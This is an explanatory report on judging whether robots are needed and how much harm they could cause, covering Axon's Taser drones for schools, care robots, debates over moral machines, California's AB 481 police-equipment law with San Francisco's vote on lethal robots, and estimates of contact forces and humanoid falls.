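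A capability can meet a need and still be too easy to abuse. The board saw a need despite its vote. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Record, in *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*, that the members unanimously understood why police might want to use less-lethal force from a distance. But some members didn't trust all 18,000 of the country's police agencies to use the drones well, and the board feared that police would use force more often if they could do it from a control panel.

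The problem is that Axon had a year of outside advice on one use of Taser drones, then publicly announced another that the board had never considered. Smith didn't invent the school use after the Uvalde shooting, since his 2019 book includes a fictional scene in which a Taser drone stops an attack on a daycare centre. But the announcement still looks like the common failure of writing a goal to fit a tool, because he was already predicting Taser drones within about three years when Defense One (2021) interviewed him, months before Uvalde.

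The announcement also described the problem in a way that ruled out most alternatives. Smith said that "the only viable response to a mass shooter is another person with a gun". That may be fair once a shooting has started, but it leaves out everything that might prevent one. If the goal is "fewer pupils are shot at school", there are many more alternatives to consider.

Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder recommend four strategies (Education Week, 2026): a team to assess safety measures, yearly surveys of how pupils and staff feel about the school, graduated support for pupils with behavioural problems, and careful selection of technology. Michael Dorn, who runs a non-profit that assesses school safety, prefers supervision, threat assessment and suicide prevention. In Von Quednow's *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting*, he says all three are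 relatively cheap and protect pupils better than many products schools buy. His evidence is his own experience, so a school board should ask for data on these measures too.

#### What happened at Uvalde, and how often it happens

The drone might not have worked even at Uvalde. The gunman shut himself in a classroom, and police waited down the hall because they thought it too dangerous to go in. They took 77 minutes to get close enough to kill him, according to Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026). A drone that reached the corridor within a minute would still have been outside the closed door. Friedman said Axon's answer was to cut holes in the doors. Tasers also can't penetrate body armour, which such attackers often wear.

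In Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, Chris Curran, a professor of educational leadership, says a drone that could get into the room might have helped because the officers were afraid to go first. But that is an argument for a drone that police bring with them, which is a smaller request than aircraft and live cameras in every school.

Uvalde also shows how bad a school shooting can be, but not how often one happens. Using the Washington Post's data, Anderson counts more than 400 school shootings between the 1999 attack at Columbine High School and September 2025, or about 15 a year. The United States has roughly 130,000 schools, so an average school would have one about every 8,000 years. Geo News uses a broader count of 233 incidents involving firearms in 2025, or about one per school every 560 years. Some schools face a higher risk than others,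 and a shooting also harms people who aren't hit. Nearly 400,000 students have experienced gun violence at school since Columbine (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

These rates matter because a school pays for the drones every year. Axon has not sold any such drones, but another company, Campus Guardian Angel, now supplies schools with drones that use sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and can ram an attacker. The service costs about $8 per student a month, according to *Photos* (Hartman, 2026), a report on the company's demonstrations. A school with 400 students, about the average, would pay $38,400 a year. One of the company's founders has said he would ideally like the drones in every American school. That would cost about $5 billion a year, or more than $300 million for each of the 15 shootings, even if the drones stopped every one. He also expects the drones to deter attackers, which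 would make them better value, but he offers no evidence that they do.

*Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that the drones have never faced a real gunman and can't break through doors. The company has applied for grants to study whether they work. The Spring Branch school district in Texas has described a possible pilot at two campuses as a way to find out whether the concept has value. But two average schools would together have a shooting about once every 4,000 years, so the pilot can't measure whether drones stop shootings. It could measure false alarms, response times in drills and whether pupils feel safer. The district would have to decide beforehand which results would lead it to reject the drones.

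#### The resignations and what Axon did next

Nine members of Axon's board resigned on June 6, 2022, four days after the announcement. (Most reports give the board 12 members, but Government Fleet gives it 13.) They wrote that the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving mass shootings and that far less harmful alternatives existed. They also objected to the constant surveillance the drones would require. One of the nine, Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the narrower police pilot. She asked how anyone could know which school to protect, and whether Axon meant to put a drone in all of them.

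Axon briefly paused the project, and Smith acknowledged that the company had moved quickly. In January 2023 he raised the idea of drones again at a company conference, though Axon told The Record that Taser drones in schools were an idea and a long way off. That month the former members published a report calling for accuracy and safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers and a human decision before any use of force. They also considered who would bear the risk, noting that Black students are four times as likely to attend a heavily monitored school.

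The Markup reports that Axon set up a new advisory council, led by one of its own executives, and in July 2023 bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of indoor drones. By then Axon was also defending armed drones on grounds closer to its original ones. It told shareholders that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal police shootings it analysed. Fatal police shootings are much more common than school massacres, so they are a better basis for a claim of need, but Axon didn't share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

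The school plan has also come back. In October 2025 Axon's president, Josh Isner, described Taser drones that would be kept on school roofs and fly to a gunman by themselves, with police deciding whether to use force, according to an interview summary, TBPN Digest's *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing, the $630M Prepared acquisition* (2025). In November 2026 Axon agreed to invest $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio and become its exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). The companies present the deal as a way to expand their service of sending drones to emergency calls. The deal doesn't show that Axon will arm the drones, but a police force that buys one should treat a later offer to add a Taser as a new request.

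### Care robots and staff shortages

The case for robots in care homes is that there are too few carers, and residents wait for help every day. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University and co-author of a recent study of legged robots, is wary of this argument. In SMBtech's *Monash Researcher Warns Ethical Frameworks For Legged Robots Are Not Keeping Pace*, he predicts that companies and governments will use the "demographic crisis" in aged care to justify robots that provide intimate services. He asks whether older people want this, and whether a machine can replace human connection. He also worries that robot companions might leave people more isolated by making them less motivated to seek company, and that robots with cameras would put vulnerable people under surveillance.

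A care-home manager could reply that Sparrow is comparing the robot with a carer the home doesn't have. If nobody is free to bring a resident a drink, a robot that brings one is an improvement, and a robot that carries laundry may give a carer time to sit and talk. This reply is good for laundry but weaker for washing or dressing someone, where contact with another person may be part of what the resident needs. It also depends on the manager not using the robot as a reason to leave the vacancy unfilled.

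The test helps here because "we are short of staff" describes something the home lacks rather than a goal, and it could justify almost any robot. A goal would be "every resident who rings for the toilet gets help within ten minutes", and the home can measure how often and at what times of day it misses this. The failures may cluster at shift changes, which a new rota could fix. If staff leave because of the pay, higher pay belongs on the list of alternatives, along with agency staff and ordinary lifting aids. Residents should also say which tasks they would accept from a machine, since they would live with it.

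Arguing from a staff shortage also tends to lead to requests for more autonomy. A trained carer with a stop control watches the lunch-tray robot described earlier for two hours a day, or 14 hours a week. If a carer used to spend those two hours carrying the trays, the robot saves no staff time unless she can safely help residents to eat while she watches it. To save the 14 hours, the home would have to let the robot work without her, among people with walking frames. Remote operators would free her too, but someone has to employ them. Anyone requesting a capability because of a shortage should therefore count the hours of supervision, cleaning and repair as well as the hours saved, all at the level of autonomy the home is asking for.

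### Whether robots need moral reasoning

Some researchers argue that robots working around people need a further capability, which is to reason about right and wrong. Philosophers call a robot that can do so without a person's input at the time an artificial moral agent. In 2018 van Wynsberghe and Robbins, in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examined the reasons for building such machines, found all of them inadequate, and called for a moratorium on selling robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. (The paper counts six reasons but discusses seven.)

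Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that a robot can work in a morally serious place, such as a hospital or a battlefield, without having a moral role there, so the spread of robots into these places doesn't make moral machines inevitable. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their other example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and passes its findings to the operator, who still makes the decision.

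Another reason given for building moral machines is safety. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that people have made dangerous machines safer with guards, sensors and limits on where they may be used. Lifts have door sensors, for example, and chainsaws are kept out of daycare centres. Defenders of moral machines reply that a complex robot will meet situations its designers never foresaw, so no list of safeguards can be complete. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such a robot works. They also see a contradiction in defending moral machines because robots are unpredictable while promising that the public will trust these robots.

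The remaining reasons for building a moral robot are that it could refuse to be misused, might reason better than people do, and would increase public trust, and that building one would teach us about human morality. In the paper's example of misuse, an older person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. It isn't obvious whether a good robot should fetch it, and a refusal would restrict the person's freedom. The objection to the reason about better reasoning is that we would already need to know the right answers to tell whether the robot had found them. People might also lose their own moral skill if they handed such decisions to machines.

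Other philosophers dispute these conclusions. Some argue that, on balance, there are strong reasons to keep developing moral machines responsibly. Others reject the moratorium and defend a presumption in favour of selling such machines. Part of the dispute is therefore about which side has the burden of proof, as it was between Thierer and RAND. Other critics agree that robots don't need moral reasoning but think the paper missed the deeper reasons why.

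The test of need narrows the disagreement. In the insulin example, the goal is that no robot gives medicine without authority. A fixed rule meets that goal, as long as the robot also calls a nurse. A rule to ask the staff would also deal with the fourth glass of wine, if staff are responsible for that decision. Moral reasoning would add something only when the rules conflict or don't cover the situation, no person can answer in time, and stopping would itself do serious harm. Supporters of moral reasoning could make their case by recording how often that happens in a particular job. If it almost never happens in a care home, a care-home robot doesn't need the capability, even if a driverless car does.

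There is also evidence that the capability brings its own risk. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield programmed a small humanoid robot to help a second robot that stood in for a person. After they made a very simple change to its logic, it became competitive or aggressive towards the "person". In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield explains that the robot calculates a value for how desirable an outcome is for the human. Reversing the sign of that value makes the robot seek the worst outcome instead of the best.

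Winfield worries about dishonest manufacturers, settings that users or engineers could change, and above all hackers. Fixed ethical rules would remove the adjustable settings, and encryption or a check with a secure server would make hacking harder, but he doubts that these measures would stop a determined attacker. He used to think the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but the work left him unsure.

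The experiment used two robots and a program in which one value controlled the behaviour, so it doesn't show that every form of moral reasoning can be reversed so easily. A large neural network may have no single number to change. The experiment also didn't test Winfield's claim that robots without explicit ethics are much harder to turn into weapons, which is a judgement. But it gives a reason to prefer a fixed rule where one is enough. If a hacker removes the rule about insulin, the robot will fetch insulin for anyone, whereas an ethical robot whose value has been reversed can already work out what would harm the resident most.

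## A legal test of need at work: police robots

California law sets a test of need for some police robots. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (2021), usually called AB 481, a police force may not acquire or use certain equipment until the elected body that oversees it has decided, at a public meeting, that no reasonable alternative would do the same job. The law took effect in 2022, and several years of decisions suggest that it makes requests public and occasionally stops one, but that councils rarely make the required comparison with alternatives.

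### What the law requires

The law's term for the equipment it covers, "military equipment", is misleading. The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 "Military Equipment" Use Policies* (2024) explains that the equipment needn't come from the military or resemble anything the military uses. The list includes armoured vehicles and tear gas, but also remotely piloted ground and air vehicles, such as bomb-disposal robots and camera drones. An unarmed robot that drives itself might not be covered, since nobody pilots it, but a council can add any equipment it thinks needs more oversight.

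Police need approval by vote before they buy, borrow or accept a donation of such equipment. They also need it before they use equipment they already own for a new purpose, in a new way or with new operators.

The police first write a use policy that describes what each item can do, what it costs, when they would use it, what training operators need and how the public can complain. They must post it online at least 30 days before the hearing. The elected body may approve the policy only if it makes four findings:

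1. The equipment is necessary because no reasonable alternative can achieve the same objective of officer and civilian safety.
2. The policy will safeguard the public's welfare, safety, civil rights and civil liberties.
3. If the police are buying the equipment, it is reasonably cost-effective compared with the available alternatives.
4. Past use followed the policy in force at the time, or the police have corrected any violations.

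The necessity finding is close to the test of need set out earlier, but the law sets safety as the goal, so a police force can't justify a robot by the wages it would save. The law doesn't define a "reasonable" alternative or specify how hard anyone has to look for one.

Every year the police must publish a report on how and why they used each type of equipment, what it cost, any complaints or violations, and what they want to acquire next. They must hold a public meeting within 30 days of the report's release. The council then votes on renewal. If a type of equipment no longer meets the four standards, the council must withdraw its approval or change the policy. A California State Assembly document describes an earlier version of the bill that would also have made police report use by census tract and analyse any discriminatory effects. The final law requires neither, which makes it harder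 for a council to judge who bears the risk.

### San Francisco's vote on lethal robots

AB 481 also applied to equipment that police already owned, and forces had to begin seeking approval for it by May 1, 2022. That is why San Francisco's Board of Supervisors debated robots that the police had been using for years.

San Francisco police had 17 ground robots, 12 of which worked. Officers used them to assess bombs and to see into places with poor visibility, and police officials said no robot had ever delivered an explosive device, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco supervisors vote to allow police to deploy robots that kill*. The department's earliest draft policy didn't specify how officers would use the robots, according to *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*, an ACLU of Northern California article by campaigners from the American Friends Service Committee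 (AFSC), a Quaker-founded organisation that had spent months opposing the robots. A later draft, quoted in Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022), allowed deadly force when a risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other force option.

On November 29, 2022, the supervisors tightened that wording and approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. The text of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) preserves the conditions. Police could use a robot as deadly force only if:

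- members of the public faced an imminent risk of death
- officers had failed to subdue the threat by other force or by de-escalation, or had evaluated those options and concluded that they wouldn't work
- the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations authorised it

Officers could therefore meet the second condition by considering the alternatives without trying any. A clause like this is hard to avoid, because there may be no time to try them while someone is shooting, but it leaves the police to judge necessity each time. The AFSC campaigners dismissed the third condition as a perfunctory check because it settled who would decide but not what would justify the decision.

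#### The arguments and the Dallas precedent

Two days after the vote, the department defended the policy in *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). It said it had no plans to fit robots with guns. In extreme circumstances, a robot could carry an explosive charge to breach a building with an armed person inside, or to incapacitate or disorient that person, and the charge might kill. Chief William Scott called this a last resort and said the city needed the option because mass violence was becoming more common. A robot would also spare officers from walking into gunfire. But the statement identified no past incident in San Francisco in which an armed robot would have saved a life. It also described the approval as letting the department go on using its tools as it always had, although the department had never used a robot this way.

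The precedent was in Dallas, where a gunman killed five officers in 2016 and police eventually killed him with an explosive carried by a robot. The Los Angeles Times calls it the first time a robot delivered explosives in the United States. Police had already fought a 45-minute gun battle and negotiated for two hours, according to Government Fleet. So the emergency San Francisco's police described does happen, and in Dallas officers tried other methods first. But a single case nationwide suggests that any one city would need the capability very rarely. The Dallas police might also have been able to keep waiting, since the gunman was holed up.

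San Francisco's Public Defender's office objected to letting police kill people remotely, and asked the board to restore wording that barred using robots for force against anyone. The AFSC campaigners argued that distance makes killing impersonal and therefore more likely. They added that San Francisco police had been 9.7 times as likely to kill Black people as white people between 2013 and 2021. This disparity is a good reason to ask who would bear the risk, though it can't show whether robots would widen the gap. They also said that police had cited the Las Vegas mass shooting to justify lethal robots, but that questioning made it clear such a robot would have been neither safe nor effective there.

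Supervisor Connie Chan, who voted for the policy, told her colleagues that under state law "we are required to approve the use of these equipments". If she meant that the board had to say yes, she had the law backwards, because AB 481 forbids approval unless all four findings hold. (She may only have meant that the police couldn't keep using the robots without a vote.)

#### The reversal and the present policy

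City policies of this kind need two votes. The opponents' press release, *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, reports that more than 100 people protested at City Hall the day before the second vote. It also mentions doubts about whether the first vote had met the state's transparency rules. On December 6, five supervisors changed sides and the board voted 8–3 to replace the conditions with a ban. Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) reports that one of the five, Gordon Mar, said he had become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities. That concern is separate from whether the police had a reasonable alternative. The board gave the amended policy final approval a week later by 10 votes to 1.

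The ban is still in force. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* says that "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." Officers may still use robots in arrests, critical incidents, warrant searches, checks of suspicious devices and training. The department still has both the robots and door-breaching explosives, so only the rule stops officers from combining them.

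The ordinance's finding of necessity is only part of one sentence, and it covers all the equipment in the policy, from robots to motor homes used as command posts. The stated reason is that there is no reasonable alternative. The finding also covers the five robots that didn't work, and it's hard to see how a broken robot could pass a serious test of necessity.

A finding that equipment is necessary can also leave open the question that divided the board. A bomb-disposal robot passes easily because the obvious alternative is to send a person. After that, the law doesn't clearly require a separate finding that killing with the robot is necessary. The board has to approve the new use, but it can do so under a vaguer standard, by finding that the policy safeguards the public. Requiring a finding of necessity for each use as well as each machine would fix this.

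In 2025 officers used small throwable camera robots seven times to locate suspects and used the other robots only for training, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The department reported no complaints, injuries or violations involving robots. It held two public meetings in February 2026 and received no feedback at either, according to a department presentation. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors renewed its approval 11–0 on June 30, 2026, in *Resolution No. 390-26*.

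A bomb robot may well be worth keeping through a year without a bomb. But the annual report gives the robots' cost as $1,445, a maintenance estimate that matches the one in the use policy. It leaves out the cost of staff and training, which AB 481 also asks for and which a supervisor would need to judge whether the robots were still worth having.

### San Diego's armoured vehicle

In July 2026, San Diego's council unanimously approved a TAC-CAT, a small armoured vehicle on tracks that an officer can drive from inside or by remote control. According to Garrick's *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT*, it has cameras and a claw that can break through doors and walls, and can release gas. Police said it would help them reach gunmen and trapped people, and get to places that ordinary emergency vehicles can't during floods and wildfires.

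The police compared the TAC-CAT with other options in San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report* (2026). The last three rows below are alternatives that the comparison leaves out:

| Alternative | The police's objection |
|---|---|
| BearCat or similar armoured truck | Protects well, but too large for tight spaces |
| Armoured SUV or pickup | Moves better, but not durable or protective enough |
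| Surplus mine-resistant vehicle | Costly to maintain and too bulky |
| Borrowing a TAC-CAT when needed | Not discussed |
| A small unarmoured robot or a drone | Not discussed |
| More time for negotiation | Not discussed |

The police compared only armoured vehicles. A small armoured vehicle is the only option if the goal is to get armour into a small space, but if the goal is to end a standoff with nobody hurt, a throwable camera robot might sometimes be enough, and San Francisco's cost less than $10,000. The impact report praises the long record of armoured vehicles in general, but gives no figures and doesn't count the incidents in which a BearCat couldn't get close enough. A separate presentation by the San Diego Police Department (2026) justifies all its equipment by saying that each tool stems from incidents where people died. A list of those incidents, with the tool that was missing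 from each, would have been much more useful to the council.

In 2025 the police borrowed a TAC-CAT from Riverside County during a 31-hour standoff with a gunman in a house. The impact report doesn't mention the loan. It shows that the police had found a use for the vehicle at least once, and that they were able to borrow one. The council needed to know how often this happens and how long a borrowed vehicle takes to arrive, because a delay that hardly matters in a 31-hour standoff could lead to deaths in a school shooting.

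The San Diego Special Weapons and Tactics Association donated the vehicle. The impact report lists its price as $365,000 and estimates maintenance at $4,000 to $8,000 a year for the expected level of use, which the city will pay. AB 481 requires the cost finding only for purchases, so a donated vehicle seems to avoid one of the four checks even though it poses the same risks to the public as a purchased one.

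San Diego also has a local rule under which a Privacy Advisory Board reviews surveillance technology. In April the board approved the vehicle in a single sentence, without giving reasons (*Board Recommendation for San Diego Police Department's Surveillance Use Policy*, 2026). Councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera said he wouldn't have voted for the vehicle without the board's approval, so the board clearly had influence. But it was reviewing a surveillance policy. The vehicle has no microphone and stores its video internally, which may have reassured the board about privacy but has no bearing on whether the police need a claw.

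The public gave almost no input. The police held meetings in all nine council districts at 3 p.m. on a Thursday in December 2025. Three people came in total, and none of them commented.

### A refusal in Minneapolis

Minneapolis, where AB 481 doesn't apply, turned down a much smaller request in the same month. Its police wanted to try sending drones to emergency calls in one precinct for 75 days, under a free contract with the manufacturer Skydio. Supporters said drones could shorten the precinct's median response time of 7 minutes 48 seconds, make calls safer and show when officers weren't needed. Residents objected to more surveillance, especially after Operation Metro Surge, a federal immigration crackdown in the area. Critics also objected to Skydio's dealings with the Israeli military and US immigration enforcement. The contract failed on a 6–6 council vote, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis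 City Council votes down drone pilot program for police department* (2026).

The proposal had several features of a good request: it addressed a problem the police could measure, covered one precinct, and had an end date. A trial might have shown whether drones improved response times, but it couldn't have answered the objections to the vendor. Under a law like California's, the council would also have had to ask whether more officers or better dispatching could do the same, and the members who distrusted Skydio could still have voted no.

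These two cases show that a council can refuse a robot even if it has no legal test of need, and that having such a test doesn't rule out unanimous approval after a limited comparison. They can't show what effect the law has, because the cities had different politics and considered different requests.

### How much the law constrains councils

The most detailed independent assessment is the Sacramento Office of the City Auditor's *Audit of Sacramento Police Department's Military Equipment Use Policy and Inventory Practices* (2025). It found that the city's police complied with AB 481 and reported more thoroughly than many of their peers. But the council's findings in four successive ordinances mirrored the wording of the law, which doesn't specify how much evidence a council needs. The auditor found no similar city that had told its police what to provide. The state's guidance repeats the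 four findings without explaining how to reach them.

Sacramento's council did at least ask why the police's proposed purchases were necessary, but legally it should have known the answer before it voted. In August 2024 it approved the police policy unanimously and, at the same meeting, directed the police to help answer that question, according to CapRadio's *Sacramento City Council unanimously approves military equipment policy for the first time* (2024).

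Other councils treat the finding just as loosely. A San Leandro ordinance declares that the police's policy is necessary, although the legal test applies to the equipment. NSPR (2026) reports that Chico's council approved its police's equipment in March by 4 votes to 3, with the more conservative members in favour and the more progressive ones against, the same split as the year before. The repeated split suggests that members voted more on their general view of the police than on evidence about each item.

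#### Missing reports

Councils also can't review what the police don't publish. In April 2026, Lindsay-Poland and Tu (2026), in *California law enforcement agency compliance with AB 481*, reported on the websites of all 58 county sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments. Only 7 sheriffs and 16 police departments, about a fifth of the total, had posted both a policy and every annual report since 2022. Eight sheriffs and two police departments had no visible policy at all. (A footnote lists nine sheriffs as fully compliant, but two of them, Kern and Monterey, also appear in a list of those missing a 2022 report, so seven is probably right.)

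Lindsay-Poland and Tu work for AFSC, the group that campaigned against San Francisco's robots, and they wrote to urge the state's attorney general to act. Still, anyone can check whether a report is on a website, and the Sacramento auditor also found that some agencies had produced no reports. The study's larger limitation is that it measures publication, not the quality of decisions. It counts Los Angeles among the police departments that had posted everything, yet the Los Angeles City Controller's *LAPD's Compliance with Military Equipment State Law AB 481* found that the department didn't adequately detail when, why and how it used its equipment.

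Police who ignore these duties face little risk. The Sacramento auditor found no clear way to enforce the law through the courts and no penalty for a late or missing report. The only sanction is that the council can withhold its approval.

#### Requests that failed or shrank

Some requests have failed, usually before a vote. In October 2025, police in Eureka withdrew a request to start researching a drone programme the day before the council was due to consider it, after privacy activists organised against it, according to DroneXL's *California police withdraws drone proposal* (2025). Supporters of the police could fairly complain, since a force has to study drones before it can compare them with alternatives.

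Oakland's police considered robots that could fire live rounds, then dropped the idea after discussions with the civilian commission that oversees the department. According to KTVU's *Oakland police no longer considering getting robots armed with shotguns*, the department attributed the decision to later talks among its leaders, while the Los Angeles Times attributes it to public backlash.

Sacramento's police also asked for less. Their approved purchases in 2024 came to $95,000, about a quarter of the previous year's request, according to Davis Vanguard's *Sacramento City Council OK's New 'Military Equipment Policy,' Purchase of Drones, Grenades*. The drop may have had other causes, but there is better evidence that the process limited the use of one device, a powerful loudspeaker that can also emit a painful warning tone. AFSC objected to the tone at a hearing, a council committee sent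 the policy back for more work, and the police then restricted the device to public announcements.

These cases fit the campaigners' account that elected officials rarely push back unless the public does. The law helps by requiring police to publish a proposal at least 30 days before a hearing, and the campaigners say San Francisco wouldn't have banned lethal robots without it. But the outcome then depends on whether people are paying attention, and although over 100 turned up to oppose lethal robots, only three came to hear about an armoured vehicle.

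Cities can set stricter rules of their own. Berkeley has done so, and its Police Accountability Board argued against repealing them in *Recommendation to Revise, Not Repeal, Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.100* (July 2025) because they provide oversight that AB 481 lacks. Sacramento's police review commission proposed that the police answer 12 questions about each type of equipment they wanted to acquire, which meant 156 answers for the 13 types on the latest list. The police said this would take far too long, and the council never formally adopted the idea.

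A shorter list might get most of the benefit. For each proposed purchase, a council could ask when existing equipment had failed and which alternatives the police had tried. In Richmond, the police want a $483,667 armoured rescue vehicle, and point to a refinery, a bridge and several schools nearby. A critic at the July 2026 hearing replied that these are places where the police might need the vehicle, not occasions when they had needed it. The police had relied on other agencies' vehicles nine times in 2025, according to Grandview Independent's *Richmond council leaves police equipment report unresolved after meeting*. The council ran out of time and didn't vote. If the police had reported how long each borrowed vehicle took to arrive and what happened in the meantime, the council could have judged whether borrowing was a reasonable alternative.

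## Estimating harm from accidents

Even a capability that people need can hurt someone. Before approving it, a buyer should estimate how often it would injure people by accident, how badly, and how much that adds to the risks they already face. (Deliberate harm needs a separate estimate, because an attacker looks for the worst case instead of meeting it by chance.)

### From hazard to residual risk

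A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as hot liquid or a moving arm. Exposure is how often people are within its reach, severity is how bad the injury would be, and probability is how likely an exposure is to end in that injury. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

Suppose a care home wants its lunch-tray robot to carry hot tea as well. (The figures are invented.) The robot would make 60 trips a day and pass within a metre of a resident on 12 of them, or 4,380 times a year. If it spills on one trip in 1,000, and half the spills near a resident land on them, the estimate is:

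4,380 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 ≈ 2.2 scalds a year

If carers now scald someone once every two years while carrying the same tea, the robot adds about 1.7 scalds a year. The comparison can also favour a robot. The head of Noble Machines, which is developing a humanoid for construction sites and mines, told Mint that working near toxic chemicals and heavy machinery is very dangerous for people. A robot doing this work might occasionally injure someone and still prevent more injuries than it causes.

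Under ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's general machine-safety standard, a designer first removes the hazard, then guards against what remains, and only then warns people about the rest. The home could serve the tea cooler, put the cups in a closed compartment, and have the robot announce itself. Warnings come last because they work only if people notice them and can get out of the way, which a resident with dementia or a walking frame may be unable to do.

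If the compartment alone stops 19 out of 20 spills, the robot would cause about one scald every nine years, which is fewer than the carers cause. But the door could trap fingers, so the home has to repeat the analysis after adding the compartment.

The probability of an accident is usually the hardest number to find, and a robot's success rate is a poor substitute for it. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) lists Google DeepMind's results for a humanoid that succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Those figures don't show how many of the failures dropped glass near someone. An attempt can also count as a success even if the robot swung its arm past someone's face.

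### How hard a robot may touch someone

A robot that works beside people without a fence has to limit the force of any contact. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification, gives limits for each part of the body, and the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 incorporates this material. For steady pressing, as when a robot arm pins someone against a table, the limit is 140 newtons on the chest (about the weight of 14 kilograms) and 65 newtons on the face. A brief blow from which the person can recoil may reach twice the steady limit on most of the body, but not on the head.

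Separate limits apply to pressure, such as 120 newtons per square centimetre on the breastbone. A force of 140 newtons produces a pressure of 14 newtons per square centimetre through a 10-square-centimetre pad, but 140 through a one-square-centimetre corner, which exceeds that limit. Fitting a narrower tool can therefore make a robot arm unsafe even if its strength stays the same.

These limits roughly mark where healthy adults start to feel pain. That makes them cautious for factory workers, but they may not protect a care home resident with brittle bones or thin skin.

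The energy of a moving arm is half its moving mass times the square of its speed. To estimate the peak force, an engineer can treat the chest as a spring:

peak force = speed × √(stiffness × moving mass)

The specification's stiffness for the chest is 25,000 newtons per metre. Assuming that the person doesn't move, which slightly overstates the force, three arms compare as follows:

| Moving mass and speed | Energy | Peak force (limit for a brief blow: 280 N) |
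|---|---|---|
| 10 kg at 1 m/s | 5 J | 500 N |
| 5 kg at 1 m/s | 2.5 J | 354 N |
| 10 kg at 0.5 m/s | 1.25 J | 250 N |

Halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter and halves the force. Halving the mass halves the energy but reduces the force by only 29%, so only the slower arm passes. However, faulty software can undo a speed limit, unlike a reduction in mass.

The strength a robot needs for its job can exceed these limits. In t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen*, Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics says that the company's humanoid, Digit, could seriously injure someone by hitting their throat with a fraction of the force it needs to carry a 22-kilogram tote. Holding up 22 kilograms takes about 216 newtons. Split between two arms, that is 108 newtons each, which is still well above the limit for the face. A robot strong enough for this job can hurt people,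 so it has to detect contact quickly or stay away from them.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

An emergency stop cuts the power, which brings a conventional machine to rest. But a humanoid needs power to balance, so pressing the button can make it fall on the person who pressed it. In a Siemens study, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap.

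A falling robot can release far more energy than a blow from its arm. Digit is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs 65 kilograms, according to t3n. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, a fall to the floor releases about 570 joules, more than 100 times the energy of the fastest arm in the table. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but some humanoids are now heavier than Digit, at nearly 200 pounds (91 kg).

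Ding and colleagues tested a smaller humanoid, Unitree's G1, moving cubes in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain covered the open side, and anyone crossing its beams triggered a radio command for the robot to stop and stay balanced. The robot stopped 0.3 to 1.0 seconds after receiving the command. The team also cut communications in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time, but twelve trials are far too few to show that falls are rare.

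Stopping time determines how far away people have to be. The standard formula is:

distance = approach speed × stopping time + an allowance for reaching through the curtain

The formula uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. The Siemens team's worst-case stopping time is about 1.1 seconds, which gives a distance of 1.76 metres before the allowance, more than the short side of the cell. That stopping time seems to include only 39 milliseconds for the radio link, although the system allows up to 192. Using the higher figure raises the distance to about 2 metres. A machine that stopped in 0.2 seconds would need only 0.32 metres. The humanoid might also be walking towards the person, which would increase the distance.

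An abrupt stop can topple the robot, so stopping faster isn't always safer. If the robot has one foot in the air, it has to put that foot down before it can stand still.

The reliability of the stop is harder to establish than its speed. In a conventional Siemens emergency stop, the two switches that cut the power are estimated to fail dangerously about once every 690 million hours. Ding and colleagues have no equivalent figure for the software that keeps the G1 upright, so they don't claim that the whole robot meets the safety level of the equipment around it.

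The order of remedies still applies. The start-up Dexmate removes most of the hazard with a wheeled base and a low-mounted battery. Agility separates Digit from workers with walls or laser barriers, and Velagapudi suggests the robot could put down its load and get onto its hands and knees before switching off. Neura Robotics says its 80-kilogram humanoid will try to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapse onto itself. Mint reports this claim without test results, so a buyer should ask for them.

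### What the known accidents show

At a trade fair, the robot Digit had been moving boxes competently for some time when it suddenly collapsed onto its front on the concrete floor and dropped its load. A robot may therefore fail without warning after a long run of good work. The fall also suggests keeping people at least the robot's height away, with extra room for whatever it is carrying. But one fall isn't enough to estimate how often falls happen, and t3n doesn't report a cause.

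In another incident, a humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China. Mint mentions it only briefly and doesn't say whether the robot failed to notice the child, lost its balance or carried out a programmed move. Whatever the cause, keeping the audience further back would have prevented the kick.

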